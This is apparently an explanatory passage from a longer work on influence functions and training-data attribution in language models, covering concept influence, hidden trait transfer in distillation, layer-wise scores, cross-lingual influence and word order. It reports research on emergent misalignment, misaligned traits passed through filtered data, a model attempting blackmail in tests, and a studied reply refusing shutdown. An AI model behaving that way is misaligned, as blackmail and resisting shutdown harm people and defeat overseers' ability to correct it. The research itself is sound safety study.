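The shutdown list includes a passage about bone marrow partly because the query is one particular reply containing the words "do not consent". Another refusal with different wording might have produced another list. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, avoid some of this dependence on wording by measuring influence on a concept. They replace the log-probability of a reply with

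$$f_{\mathbf v}(\theta)=\mathbf v^\top\mathbf a_\ell(x;\theta)$$

Here $\mathbf a_\ell$ is the list of internal activations in layer $\ell$ when the model processes a test input $x$, and $\mathbf v$ is a direction in those activations that represents a concept such as "evil". The rest of the influence formula stays the same, so the score estimates how much a training example would strengthen the concept. For the shutdown exchange, researchers could use a direction that represents the wish to survive. The scores would still depend on the test input, but no longer on the probability of each word in the reply.

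Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned two open models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the highest-ranked ones, and trained again. Another language model then rated how evil the new model's answers were from 0 to 100.

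Removing the top examples substantially reduced the rating in every setting. On the smaller model, the concept scores worked better than ordinary influence functions for all four datasets, although Kowal and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable overall. A much simpler method was often competitive. It measures how strongly each training example activates the concept, and it took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. However, it may give a high score to text that the model would already have written, which would change little in training.

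This is stronger evidence about causes than a list of passages, because Kowal and colleagues removed the examples and measured what happened. But their task was much easier than explaining the shutdown reply, because the datasets were small, half of each consisted of bad examples, and the researchers knew in advance which concept they were looking for. A pretraining corpus contains billions of passages, and nobody knows which matter or which concept connects them.

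Measuring a concept probably would not distinguish imitation from lasting goals either. A direction for "evil" could be active both when a model writes dialogue for a villain and when it describes aims of its own, so training text that strengthens the direction would score highly in both cases.

### Traits that leave no visible sign in the text

The evidence so far depends on a person being able to recognise the relevant text by reading it. Experiments on distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model, suggest that people cannot always do this. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes research in which a teacher seemed to pass on a preference for owls through data that researchers had filtered to remove the trait.

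Harmful traits can spread in the same way. In one experiment Anthropic describes, a student model learned from the written reasoning of a misaligned teacher model. The researchers kept only correct answers with reasoning that appeared harmless, but the student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Language models could not reliably find the hidden traits in the data when asked to.

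Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised the possibility in Scientific American that the filters had missed some clues. Alex Cloud, one of the researchers, replied that when the training data consisted of numbers, even the model that wrote them could not pick out those associated with a trait better than chance. This makes an obvious leak unlikely in that experiment, but a subtle one is harder to rule out when the data is ordinary prose.

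Models can inherit traits such as a tendency to blackmail. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The model attempted blackmail in the same kind of test Anthropic had used. Engels and Nanda traced this largely to the teacher model that wrote the example answers. Replacing its answers to a small set of prompts with a different teacher's answers removed the behaviour, but deleting those prompts and their answers did not.

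An influence score estimates the effect of adding or removing a passage. Removing these prompts changed little, so a perfectly accurate estimate of removal would have made them look unimportant, even though replacing their answers had a large effect. One possible explanation is that traces of the trait were spread through the rest of the data. Removing a few examples would then leave enough traces to sustain the trait, while good examples of the right kind could counteract them. Engels and Nanda list seven possible reasons why filtering fails, including mild versions of a trait that filters do not catch, but they have not identified the exact examples responsible.

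*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) describes experiments in which distillation passed on negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship, sometimes even after researchers had removed the documents that obviously showed them. The paper also introduces GradDiff, a method that identified a trait hidden in a test dataset without using labels. Analysing the data with a model may therefore find patterns that human readers miss.

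Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used a teacher model that tended to favour gambles and sometimes made up reasons for breaking a rule against them. Its student models learned to do the same, even from dilemmas where either choice was allowed. None of the training answers broke a rule, so a filter for violations would have found nothing to remove, though a careful reader might have noticed the teacher's bias towards gambles.

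*Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* reports that when models were trained repeatedly on the outputs of earlier models, traits such as misalignment usually faded or stayed at the same level, and rarely grew stronger.

Hidden traits probably don't explain the replies that Grosse and colleagues studied, since people wrote most of the text available for pretraining at that time. They are a bigger problem for anyone who repeats the study on a recent model, because developers now train on large amounts of text written by other models. Top-ranked passages about cooking or tax law might then look like noise even though they had passed on a reluctance to be shut down from the model that wrote them.

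## Splitting influence by layer

The influence scores discussed so far are totals for a whole model. Grosse and colleagues also split each total by layer to see where in the network a passage's influence arises and whether different layers respond to different kinds of text.

### Writing a score as a sum

EK-FAC makes this division possible because it ignores curvature that links different layers and inverts each layer's part separately. If the subscript $\ell$ marks the part of a gradient that belongs to layer $\ell$, the score becomes

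$$\text{score}(z_m)\approx\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left[-\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\ell f(\theta^s)^\top(\hat{\mathbf{G}}_\ell+\lambda_\ell\mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\nabla_\ell\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^s)\right]$$

Each term in the sum is one layer's contribution. A contribution can be negative even if the total is positive. For example, three layers might contribute 0.05, −0.01 and 0.06 to a score of 0.10.

Without this simplification, a score doesn't divide so neatly. Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, and its curvature matrix is

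$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

A new passage pushes only the first weight, with a force of 1, and the query's log-probability rises equally with either weight. In the full calculation, leaving out damping and the factor $1/N$, the first weight moves by 2/3 and the second by −1/3, giving a score of 1/3. The second weight moves because its change offsets part of the first weight's effect on the model's predictions on other text. If we ignore the link between the weights, the first moves by 1/2, the second doesn't move, and the score is 1/2. This simplified score is 50% too high and attributes all the influence to the first layer.

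*ExPLAIND* (2025) divides influence differently, by scoring every parameter at every training step and then adding up the scores for a chosen layer, step or set of training examples. The totals can show when in training a layer mattered, which the 2023 method cannot do.

### An even average

In the 2023 study, Grosse and colleagues found that influence in the 52 billion parameter model was, on average, spread nearly evenly from the bottom layers to the top, although summaries of the study can give the impression that it is concentrated in the middle. They took the 500 most influential sequences for each of 50 randomly selected queries, which gave 25,000 scores. They then divided the layers into nine blocks and averaged each block's contribution to the scores.

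Some of this evenness comes from the method. If all the gradients in one layer were ten times larger, the product of the two gradients in the formula would be 100 times larger, but so would the layer's curvature. The damping would grow by the same factor, because it is a fixed fraction of the layer's mean curvature, so the layer's contribution would stay the same. A layer therefore cannot dominate the total just by having large gradients, as it could in a plain dot product.

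### Different layers for different queries

For individual queries, influence is spread much less evenly across layers. The table shows which layers had the highest influence for each kind of query, based on the top 50 sequences.

| Kind of query | Example | 52 billion | 810 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous quotation | The opening of *Anna Karenina* | Upper layers | Upper layers |
| Simple fact | What water is composed of | Upper layers | Upper layers |
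| Mathematics and code | Natalia's clips, binary search | Middle layers | No clear pattern |
| Translation | English to Mandarin | Middle layers | Middle layers |
| Role-play | The paperclips plan | Mostly middle, some lower and upper | Middle layers, with exceptions |

The exceptions for the smaller model are the queries about becoming superintelligent and about the bargain between the assistant's modules. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the pattern is missing for mathematics and code because the smaller model understands these subjects less well. Another possible explanation is that the passages listed as influential may be irrelevant, like those for the babysitter query. Their layer profile would then reveal little about how the model does arithmetic.

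None of these kinds of query has its influence mainly in the lower layers, so averaging the five profiles alone would not give an even spread. The average may be even because the concentrations are mild or because other queries depend more on the lower layers. It also includes passages further down each list, since it uses the top 500 instead of the top 50.

The structure of the gradient suggests why quotations and facts might depend on the upper layers. Because each token's gradient is the product of input activations $a$ and output gradients $s$, the contribution from one token in the query and one in the passage is, without the curvature correction, proportional to

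$$(a_q\cdot a_m)\,(s_q\cdot s_m)$$

The contribution is large only if both pairs match. Near the top of the network, the output gradient depends heavily on which token comes next, so texts that continue with the same words match well there. Near the bottom, the activations mostly reflect the tokens the model has just read. Matches in the middle layers depend less directly on either the next token or the tokens just read. Grosse and colleagues propose a similar division between layers to explain the effect of word order.

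### Ranking passages with a third of the layers

The profiles show how much each layer contributes to the score of a passage that already ranks highly. Grosse and colleagues also recalculated the scores on the 52-billion-parameter model using only the lower, middle or upper third of its layers, to see which passages ranked highest for each third. They report that the middle third tended to give the most abstract matches, with influence spread over more of each passage's tokens.

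The clearest example is the inflation query, whose completion is "the Consumer Price Index". For the upper third of the layers, the most influential passage explains how India measures retail inflation with its consumer price index. For the lower third, it is a report on the American index for July 2018. For the middle third, it is a guide to economic indicators, including the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence. Only the guide lacks the phrase "Consumer Price Index", though it contains some of the same words in "Consumer Confidence" and "Home Price Index".

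The contrast is less clear for the query in which the assistant wants to become superintelligent. The top passage for the upper third of layers is about companies that learn fast enough to "survive and thrive", a phrase from the assistant's reply. For the middle third, it is the article about the coffee-fetching robot. For the lower third, it is a discussion of fake video that contains the word "superintelligent". This passage also imagines an AI, built by a regime to eliminate threats, turning on the regime's leaders, so it matches the query in both wording and subject.

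To save computation, the researchers drew the candidates from the 10,000 sequences that already ranked highest with all layers included. A passage that scored 0.02 in the middle layers and −0.02 in the upper ones would total zero and miss this list. The test therefore shows how the ranking within a preselected group changes when only one third of the layers is counted, and that group may not include the full scan's best match for the middle layers.

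This selection probably makes the inflation result more striking. Influence for simple facts lies mostly in the upper layers, so most candidates were probably selected for their influence there, where shared wording matters. Yet the top passage for the middle third of layers did not contain the key phrase. The published evidence is limited to the top passage from each third for two queries. Raters could test the pattern on many more queries, without knowing which layers each passage was chosen for.

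The inflation example also shows that the most abstract match is not always the most useful. The guide to economic indicators does not explain how people measure inflation, while the passages from the other two thirds do.

### Missing parameters and missing links

The profiles cover only MLP parameters, so "upper layers" means the MLP parts of the upper layers. Including attention could change the shape of a profile. EK-FAC can also be applied to attention parameters. Chen and colleagues used it to trace the origins of induction heads, applying it to the query and key matrices of attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens a head draws on. They fitted each pair of matrices together because the attention pattern depends on the product of the two.

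*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) gives one reason to expect attention to matter. It ranks a model's weights by their role in a behaviour, here refusing requests. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the selected weights came disproportionately from the second quarter of the layers and from the attention value matrices, which determine what information a head passes on. In a 1-billion-parameter model, they were spread fairly evenly, with slightly fewer in the early layers. The pattern was clearer in the larger model, as in the 2023 profiles for mathematics and code.

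The other gap is the missing curvature between layers. Hong and colleagues found that this curvature became much stronger in deeper networks. In networks trained for 100 epochs, ignoring it accounted for 9% of the accuracy lost by using K-FAC instead of the exact Hessian with one hidden layer, 25% with four and 26% with eight. The 52 billion parameter model is far deeper than any of these networks.

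There is also a theoretical reason the links may matter less in language models. Hong and colleagues cite a proof that, in certain simple networks, curvature between blocks of parameters becomes small relative to curvature within them as the number of possible outputs grows. A language model has tens of thousands of possible outputs, compared with ten for a digit classifier. However, the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, before training.

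As the two-weight example shows, ignoring a link can move credit from one layer to another as well as change the total. A method could therefore rank passages well but divide their scores among the layers incorrectly, and comparing total scores with the PBRF might not reveal the error.

### Which layers give useful scores

Before 2023, many studies computed influence for only the last layer, because computing it for a whole model takes a lot of time and memory. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argued that the last layer was a poor choice because of what they called the cancellation effect. If 500 training examples push a weight up and another 500 push it down equally hard, the weight hardly moves, but every example still gets a large influence score. They expected the effect to be worse in later layers, where different examples share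 more of the same processing.

They tested this on a small network that sorts news articles by topic, using TracIn, a method that adds up gradient dot products from several points in training. The average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. The researchers then removed the examples estimated to have helped a prediction most and retrained the network. Its output for the correct class fell by an average of 0.077 when they ranked the examples by the first layer, and by 0.016 when they ranked them by the last layer.

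For transformers, Yeh and colleagues recommended using the word-embedding layer, which converts each token into a list of numbers. Scores from this layer depend on the tokens that two texts share and also on the context of those tokens, because the gradient for each token passes back through all the higher layers. Every text has the same start and end markers, so two texts with no words in common can still influence each other. Low layers can therefore carry information about meaning, and a match there may reflect more than shared wording. The researchers also warned that their findings on the last layer might not apply to models that generate text.

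Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, challenged the recommendation. They added errors to eight language-classification datasets and fine-tuned four models. For each group of layers, they then removed the 30% of examples ranked least helpful by that group's influence scores and retrained. The amount of cancellation in a layer had little or no correlation with accuracy after retraining.

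Early and middle attention layers often worked best, but the results varied by model. In Mistral 7B, one method did best with the second quarter of the model's 32 layers, winning 71% of its comparisons with other settings. In RoBERTa-Large, an older and smaller model, the last quarter of the attention layers worked best. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using any group of layers worked no better than removing examples at random.

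The results also depended on how the researchers combined scores. With ordinary averaging, TracIn scores from Mistral's final classification layer ranked 12th among the settings. When the researchers instead chose which training examples to remove by a vote across test examples, the same layer tied for first. The last layer's apparent weakness therefore came partly from averaging, which lets a few very large scores dominate.

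Vitel and Chhabra also found that training examples received similar scores in neighbouring layers, but that scores from early, middle and late layers correlated only weakly. This supports the 2023 finding that different text scores highly in different parts of a network, and the evidence comes from attention layers, which the 2023 study left out.

*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (Gu, Pang and Shen, 2026) tests more directly whether middle layers depend less on wording. The researchers used gradients to choose fine-tuning examples that resemble a target task, then reworded or reformatted the task's examples without changing their content. These changes could drastically alter the selection made by LESS, a standard method that uses gradients from all layers. For the HellaSwag test, two selections LESS made with a Llama model typically shared only 23%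 of their combined examples.

Gu and colleagues then looked for a layer with strong gradients that changed little under rewording. They standardised both quantities across layers and gave each layer the score

$$S_\ell=\hat\mu_\ell-0.7\,\hat\sigma_\ell$$

where $\hat\mu_\ell$ is the strength of the layer's gradients and $\hat\sigma_\ell$ is how much they vary between versions of the same example. The best layer was always near the middle, between layers 12 and 16 of 32 in the Llama model and between 18 and 23 of 36 in a Qwen model. Using that layer alone raised the average overlap between selections from 48% to 56% for Llama and from 40% to 47% for Qwen.

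These results fit the idea that middle layers respond more to content than to phrasing, but they do not show that middle layers are the most stable, because strong gradients also raise the score. Stability under rewording is a weaker property than abstraction. A layer could give the same score to two phrasings of a fact about inflation without linking either to a general guide to the economy.

Averaging the similarity scores of the best five layers improved the fine-tuned models by only about 0.2 percentage points over using one layer. This is compatible with the even spread of influence in the 2023 study because the two tasks differ. One good layer may be enough to pick useful training data, since many different selections can work well. Explaining a particular reply requires the contributions of all the layers, and Grosse and colleagues warn that using only the last layer would probably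 miss important kinds of influence.

### Where models store facts

Grosse and colleagues write that their middle-layer results agree with earlier work on where language models store knowledge. The main study they cite is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng and colleagues, which used a method called causal tracing. Meng's team disrupted a model's representation of a sentence's subject so that the model could no longer complete a fact about that subject. They then restored the original activity in one part of the network and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered.

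Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring MLP activity had an average effect of up to 6.6%, compared with 1.6% for attention. The most important MLP layers were in the middle of the network. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar structure in GPT-J and used the tracing results to choose a range of layers in which to edit facts.

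These results agree only partly with the 2023 study. Influence on simple factual queries was highest in the upper layers, although one might expect it to be highest in the middle layers if those store facts. For the inflation query, the top passage for the middle third of the layers did not contain the fact. Perhaps the large model already retrieves such common facts reliably, so another example mostly adjusts how strongly the upper layers favour the right words. Influence would then be highest in the layers where training can still improve the model's answer, whereas causal tracing identifies the parts the model uses to recall facts it has already learned.

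Even a clear location would not show where editing the model would work best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) notes that researchers often check a location by editing the model there and seeing whether its answer changes. A successful edit does not show that the location was necessary, that it was the best choice, or that edits work better where the tracing effect is stronger. The paper reports surprising differences between the layers that tracing identifies and those where editing succeeds.

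In an influence profile, a high contribution from the upper layers means that changes in those layers account for much of the estimated effect when the whole model adjusts to a new passage. The rest of the network might still learn the same fact if researchers froze the upper layers. They could test this by training three copies of a model on an influential passage, updating a different third of the layers in each copy, and comparing how much the probability of the completion rises.

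## Translating the query: influence across languages

Translating a query removes nearly all the wording it shares with an English passage. If the passage still makes the translated reply more probable, the influence probably comes from meaning or from the few surface features that remain after translation. Grosse and colleagues used translated queries to test whether English training text affects what a model writes in other languages.

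### The experiment

The researchers chose two English queries, the shutdown exchange and "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". For each query and each of the four models, they took the ten English training sequences with the highest scores. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish by hand and scored the same ten sequences against the translations. This needed little computation, because a translated query requires only one new vector $\mathbf{v}_q$ and its dot products with ten training gradients.

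In the 810 million parameter model, the English sequences had negligible influence on the translated queries. The influence rose gradually with model size, and Anthropic describes it as considerably stronger in larger models. Grosse and colleagues present the scores as shaded grids, with a row for each language and a column for each sequence, which show the direction of the trend more clearly than its size.

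Saturation cannot easily explain this result, because it pushes scores down as models grow, and here they went up.

### Which passages the test used

Each model had its own list of ten sequences, which complicates the comparison. The small model's passages for the shutdown exchange share little with it except wording, so nothing connects them to the query once it is translated into Korean. The small model would have failed this test even if other English passages, further down its list, affected its Korean replies. For this query, the result partly repeats the earlier finding that the small model responds to shared words.

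The water query is less open to this objection, because even the small model's list probably includes statements of what water is made of. Those statements still had almost no influence on the Korean and Turkish versions of the query. Scoring one fixed set of passages with all four models would have settled the question for both queries.

The experiment also had no English paraphrase for comparison. The ten sequences had the highest scores out of millions for one exact wording, so any rewording would probably lower their scores. For example, if they kept half their influence on an English paraphrase and a tenth on the Korean version, the rewording would account for a twofold drop and the change of language for a further fivefold drop.

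The translations also differ slightly from the original. The Turkish assistant says twice that it enjoys living and learning, while the Korean one says only that it likes living and wants to continue what it is doing. So small differences between the Korean and Turkish scores mean little.

### Labels and shared tokens

Grosse and colleagues left the labels "Human:" and "Assistant:" in English in both translations of the shutdown exchange. The labels are part of the prompt, so they do not count towards the score directly, but they affect the activations the model uses to predict the reply. An English passage laid out as a conversation could match the Korean query partly because of these labels. Several of the large model's top passages feature a machine talking with people.

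Recent evidence suggests that an example's format can strongly affect its gradient. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five English benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and structured data. They compared the gradients of the rewritten examples in models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. Different benchmarks in the same format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after correction for noise. The same benchmark in two different kinds of format had a similarity of about zero.

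Kim and colleagues studied fine-tuning examples and note that the influence of pretraining documents is a separate question. They also compared plain gradients, without EK-FAC's curvature correction. Their result is a reason to check the labels, but it does not show that the labels caused the cross-lingual scores.

The English labels seem to have had a limited role. The smallest model was given the same labels but showed almost no influence across languages. The water query is a plain sentence with no labels, yet its scores followed the same trend. A large model could still make more use of the labels than a small one. Researchers could test this by keeping the English labels and replacing the Korean conversation with one about another topic, such as cooking. If the same English passages still scored highly, the labels would be responsible.

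Even the water query may share some text with its Turkish translation, since the Turkish words for hydrogen and oxygen are "hidrojen" and "oksijen". Korean is a cleaner test because it uses a different script.

Shared tokens help models early in training. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages, saved it every 185 million tokens, and regularly asked it to translate single words. The model first learned to translate words that are spelled the same in both languages, mostly by copying. Copying also caused errors. When asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French, the model copied the first three letters and wrote "irréparable". It began to translate words with no tokens in common only after about 11 billion tokens of training.

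This order resembles the trend in the 2023 study, except that it appears as training progresses rather than as model size increases. In both cases, links that depend on shared tokens appear before those that do not. Körner and colleagues studied only one model size, so they cannot tell whether a larger model would have reached the second stage sooner.

### How much comes from each language

In the translated-query test, the influence estimates indicate that English text can affect a Korean reply. The test does not show how much of the reply comes from English, because Grosse and colleagues scored no Korean or Turkish training text. For example, an English story might raise the probability of the Korean refusal by 1% while a similar story in Korean raises it by 20%. They also did not test whether Korean text affects English replies.

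A few months earlier, Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023), in *How do languages influence each other?*, had compared languages directly, though only for fine-tuning. They used TracIn to find the most influential examples for test predictions in each language, then counted how many came from each training language. The models relied on examples from several languages, and did so more as fine-tuning went on. Examples from other languages sometimes reinforced what the models had learned from the test language and sometimes added to it.

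That count gives the share of influence, a figure the 2023 pretraining study lacks. But fine-tuning examples in different languages usually teach the same task, so a French example can help with a German one by teaching that task. A story in a pretraining corpus has no such built-in connection to a reply in another language. *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks* (2023) later used the same framework to study parts of a model that specialise in one language.

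In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining with a simpler method that needs no gradients. They tested OLMo-7B, an open model trained mostly on English, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, including Korean and Turkish. For each fact, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer in the language of the question. The logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer.

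For each language, Liu and colleagues chose the count that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. The model still got 238 facts right in Korean and 373 in Turkish whose counts were below this threshold. They attribute these answers mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. As evidence, they found that the model's internal representations of a question and its English version were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong.

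These figures probably overstate the transfer. The Turkish threshold was 3,068 documents, so many of the 373 facts may have been fairly common in Turkish text. Many of the surprising answers are also to questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is on, so a model can sometimes guess them. Liu and colleagues call transfer limited and say that establishing causes would require changing the training data.

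### Removing one language's evidence

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training an English model of 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some English. In one version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts, so the model could only know these facts from English or guess them.

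Each test question had five possible answers, with the wrong ones chosen to be plausible. The table shows how often each model chose the right answer in Persian for facts it got right in English.

| Persian training text | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Sentences mentioning the subjects removed | 39.9% |
| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 48.9% |
| Complete | 59.7% |
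| Similar amount of unrelated text removed | 61.6% |

Without any Persian text about the subjects, the model still improved by 12.4 percentage points, about two fifths of the 32.2-point improvement with the complete Persian text. Some of that improvement may reflect easier facts instead of transfer. But the same model scored only 24.4% on facts it got wrong in English, a gap of 15.5 points, compared with 3.4 points for the model with no Persian training. The larger gap suggests that some of the improvement came from transfer.

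Transfer depended heavily on how often the subject appeared in English. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions transferred at a rate little better than guessing, while the rate was 46% to 51% for subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions. For Persian subjects, which are much rarer in English text, it was 25%.

Oji and colleagues found this transfer in a model smaller than the smallest one in the 2023 study, so the negligible scores at 810 million parameters are less likely to mean that languages had no influence on each other at all. The comparison is loose, because their model was trained on a lot of Persian and their test measures the combined effect of many passages, each of which might have a tiny score.

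The link between languages might also come from documents that contain both. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* by training models with 1.35 billion parameters on English plus French, German or Spanish. Removing the roughly 2% of documents that mixed two languages cut the average BLEU score, which measures agreement with human translations, from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents with parallel translations, about 0.3% of the corpus, raised it to 20.2.

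Removing the mixed documents had little effect on other abilities. Accuracy on questions that combined two languages fell by about 10%, and scores on tests of understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4%. An English passage could therefore affect a reply in another language even if the corpus contained few translations. However, Shao and colleagues studied only European languages in the Latin script. Their filter also kept documents with less than about 2% of their text in the second language, so the training data still included some foreign words in context.

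### Shared features inside the model

Circuit tracing provides evidence from a trained model's internal activity rather than from influence scores. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers using "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept.

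In one example, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. Of 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. The researchers then suppressed the features for "opposite" and activated features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a word meaning "small" in the language of each prompt. The researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength, but the experiment shows that these features affect the answer in all three languages.

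To measure sharing more generally, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many subjects with their translations and recorded which features were active in each version. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the sets of active features, the overlap is

$$\frac{|F_1\cap F_2|}{|F_1\cup F_2|}$$

If 60 features are active in each language and 40 of them are shared, there are 80 distinct features and the overlap is $40/80=0.5$. The researchers compared this overlap with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Sharing was greatest in the middle layers and low near the input and output. Sharing was also greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets, such as English and Chinese.

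Shared features would help produce influence across languages. Without the curvature correction, a pair of tokens contributes to the influence score the similarity of their activations times the similarity of their output gradients. Suppose all these vectors have length 1, and a fraction $p$ of their squared length lies in directions that both languages use in the same way. For two texts with the same meaning, each similarity is $p$ and the contribution is $p^2$. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 would therefore raise the contribution 25-fold, from 0.01 to 0.25, which might make a negligible score noticeable.

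If so, most cross-lingual influence should arise in the middle layers. That fits the layer profiles for translation queries in the 2023 study, although Grosse and colleagues do not report such profiles for the Korean and Turkish queries. Other studies place the sharing in slightly different layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, features that respond to 9 to 15 languages lie mostly in the early to middle layers, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025).

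A model could learn the same feature from several languages at once, so shared features do not show that English text taught it a particular reply. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that shared representations form even in models trained without a dominant language. In Haiku, however, English has a special role, because the multilingual features are often more strongly connected to English words than to their equivalents in other languages.

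### Whether transfer grows with size

The 2023 influence scores and the feature overlaps both increase with model size, although Lindsey and colleagues compared only two models. However, a 2025 study by Goldman and colleagues, cited by Oji and colleagues, found that larger models recall more facts overall but are not much better at transferring them between languages.

These findings are compatible if the model uses shared features to represent a question but needs separate training to produce the answer in each language. A story about a lonely computer could then make a Korean refusal slightly more probable, while the model might still fail to recall in Korean a fact it learned in English. Influence scores can detect that small increase in probability, but a recall test measures only whether the model gets the answer right. Scoring English and Korean training passages on the same Korean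 queries in models of several sizes would show whether the English share of the influence grows with scale.

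## Reordering the training text: sensitivity to word order

Translating a query changes its words but tends to keep its ideas in the same order. For example, "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" normally still begins with water in Korean or Turkish. Grosse and colleagues also tested what happens when a training text keeps its words but their order changes. Reordering had a surprisingly large effect on the text's influence, even in the same models that seemed to link an English story to a Korean reply.

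### The office before the man

The effect first appeared in the top passages for the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", where only the name counts as the completion. According to Grosse and colleagues, a phrase like "first President of the United States" consistently comes before the name in these passages. In the larger models' passages, the wording of the phrase varies widely but the order stays the same.

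Ordinary text is a poor test of this pattern because, as Grosse pointed out in his 2023 talk, writers may mention the office first more often. Many passages also repeat the name, which makes the order unclear. One of those printed for the 810 million parameter model, on the election of 1792, mentions the "inauguration of George Washington as President of the United States", which puts the man before the office. The pattern also cannot describe everything that ranked highly, since most of the passages the crowdworkers read for the 52 billion parameter model do not mention Washington.

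### Two invented facts

To test word order by itself, Grosse and colleagues wrote their own training sentences and scored their influence. This took little computation because they didn't have to scan the training data.

The word-order tests used two invented facts. One was that Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia, and the other was that a substance called gleem consists of hydrogenium and oxium. Each query ended with the completion, which was the president's name in the first and the two substances in the second. The models could not have learned these facts already, so a sentence could raise the probability of the completion only if the models learned something new from it. Tests with real facts gave similar results.

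For each fact, they compared six groups of sentences. In the table, "answer" means the text of the completion.

| Sentence scored | Influence on the query |
|---|---|
| Reworded, with the same meaning and the answer still last | Consistently high |
| Answer removed | Near zero |
| Meaning changed | Reduced |
| Unrelated text | Near zero |
| Same fact with the answer first | Much lower, but not zero |
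| Answer first, with the office or "gleem" removed | About the same as for the full reversed sentence |

Rewording a sentence hardly changed its score, so the models were not just memorising it. Sentences without the name scored near zero, which Grosse et al. also took as a sign that the relation matters. But the query measures only the probability of the name, and a sentence without the name does not train the model to predict it. Changing the relation in a sentence lowered its score, which is better evidence that the relation matters.

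The last row of the table shows that the models do not learn even a weak version of the fact from the reversed sentences. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" has about the same influence with the office removed, so all of its influence seems to come from the name.

Training on a name alone can raise the probability of the whole completion because the name consists of several tokens. After training on "Zorald Pfaff" in any context, a model is more likely to continue "Zorald" with "Pfaff", even if it has learned nothing about who governed Astrobia.

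### Flipping a translation

Grosse and colleagues found the same effect in translation. The query gives a short English text about playing frisbee with a dog, and the completion is its Mandarin translation. Most of the top 100 passages contain English statements followed by their Mandarin translations, rather than the other way round.

The researchers then swapped the order within these passages. They write that this reduced the influence by at least a factor of ten, and that some of the remaining influence may be noise. But the example they print shows a smaller drop. It is a text about a singer's career, with each English sentence followed by its translation, and these are its scores on the 52 billion parameter model:

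| Version of the text | Influence score |
|---|---|
| English, then Mandarin | 0.116 |
| Mandarin, then English | 0.030 |
| Mandarin only | 0.020 |

Swapping the order cut the score by a factor of about four. The score for Mandarin alone may explain the difference. Training on Mandarin helps the model write the completion whether or not the text contains a translation, just as the bare name helped with the Astrobia query. Subtracting the Mandarin-only score of 0.020 from the other two scores leaves the English contributing 0.096 in the original order and 0.010 in the reversed one, a drop of almost tenfold. This calculation is rough because the English also changes how the model processes the Mandarin.

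Even the remaining 0.010 could come from the model learning to switch from English to Mandarin rather than learning to translate backwards. The sentences alternate between languages, so in the reversed text most Mandarin sentences still follow an English one, though not the one they translate.

### Why order might matter in a transformer

Grosse and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the different roles of a transformer's layers. When the model processes "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", the lower layers begin turning the words into more abstract representations, and the upper layers then predict the exact next token. The lower layers should therefore represent the office, and the upper layers the name.

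In the reversed sentence, the name Zorald Pfaff comes before the office, so the lower layers represent the name as input and the upper layers learn to predict the office. Because each layer has its own weights, changing how the lower layers represent the name does not directly change how the upper layers predict it. Learning the reversed sentence therefore does little to help the model predict the name in the original query.

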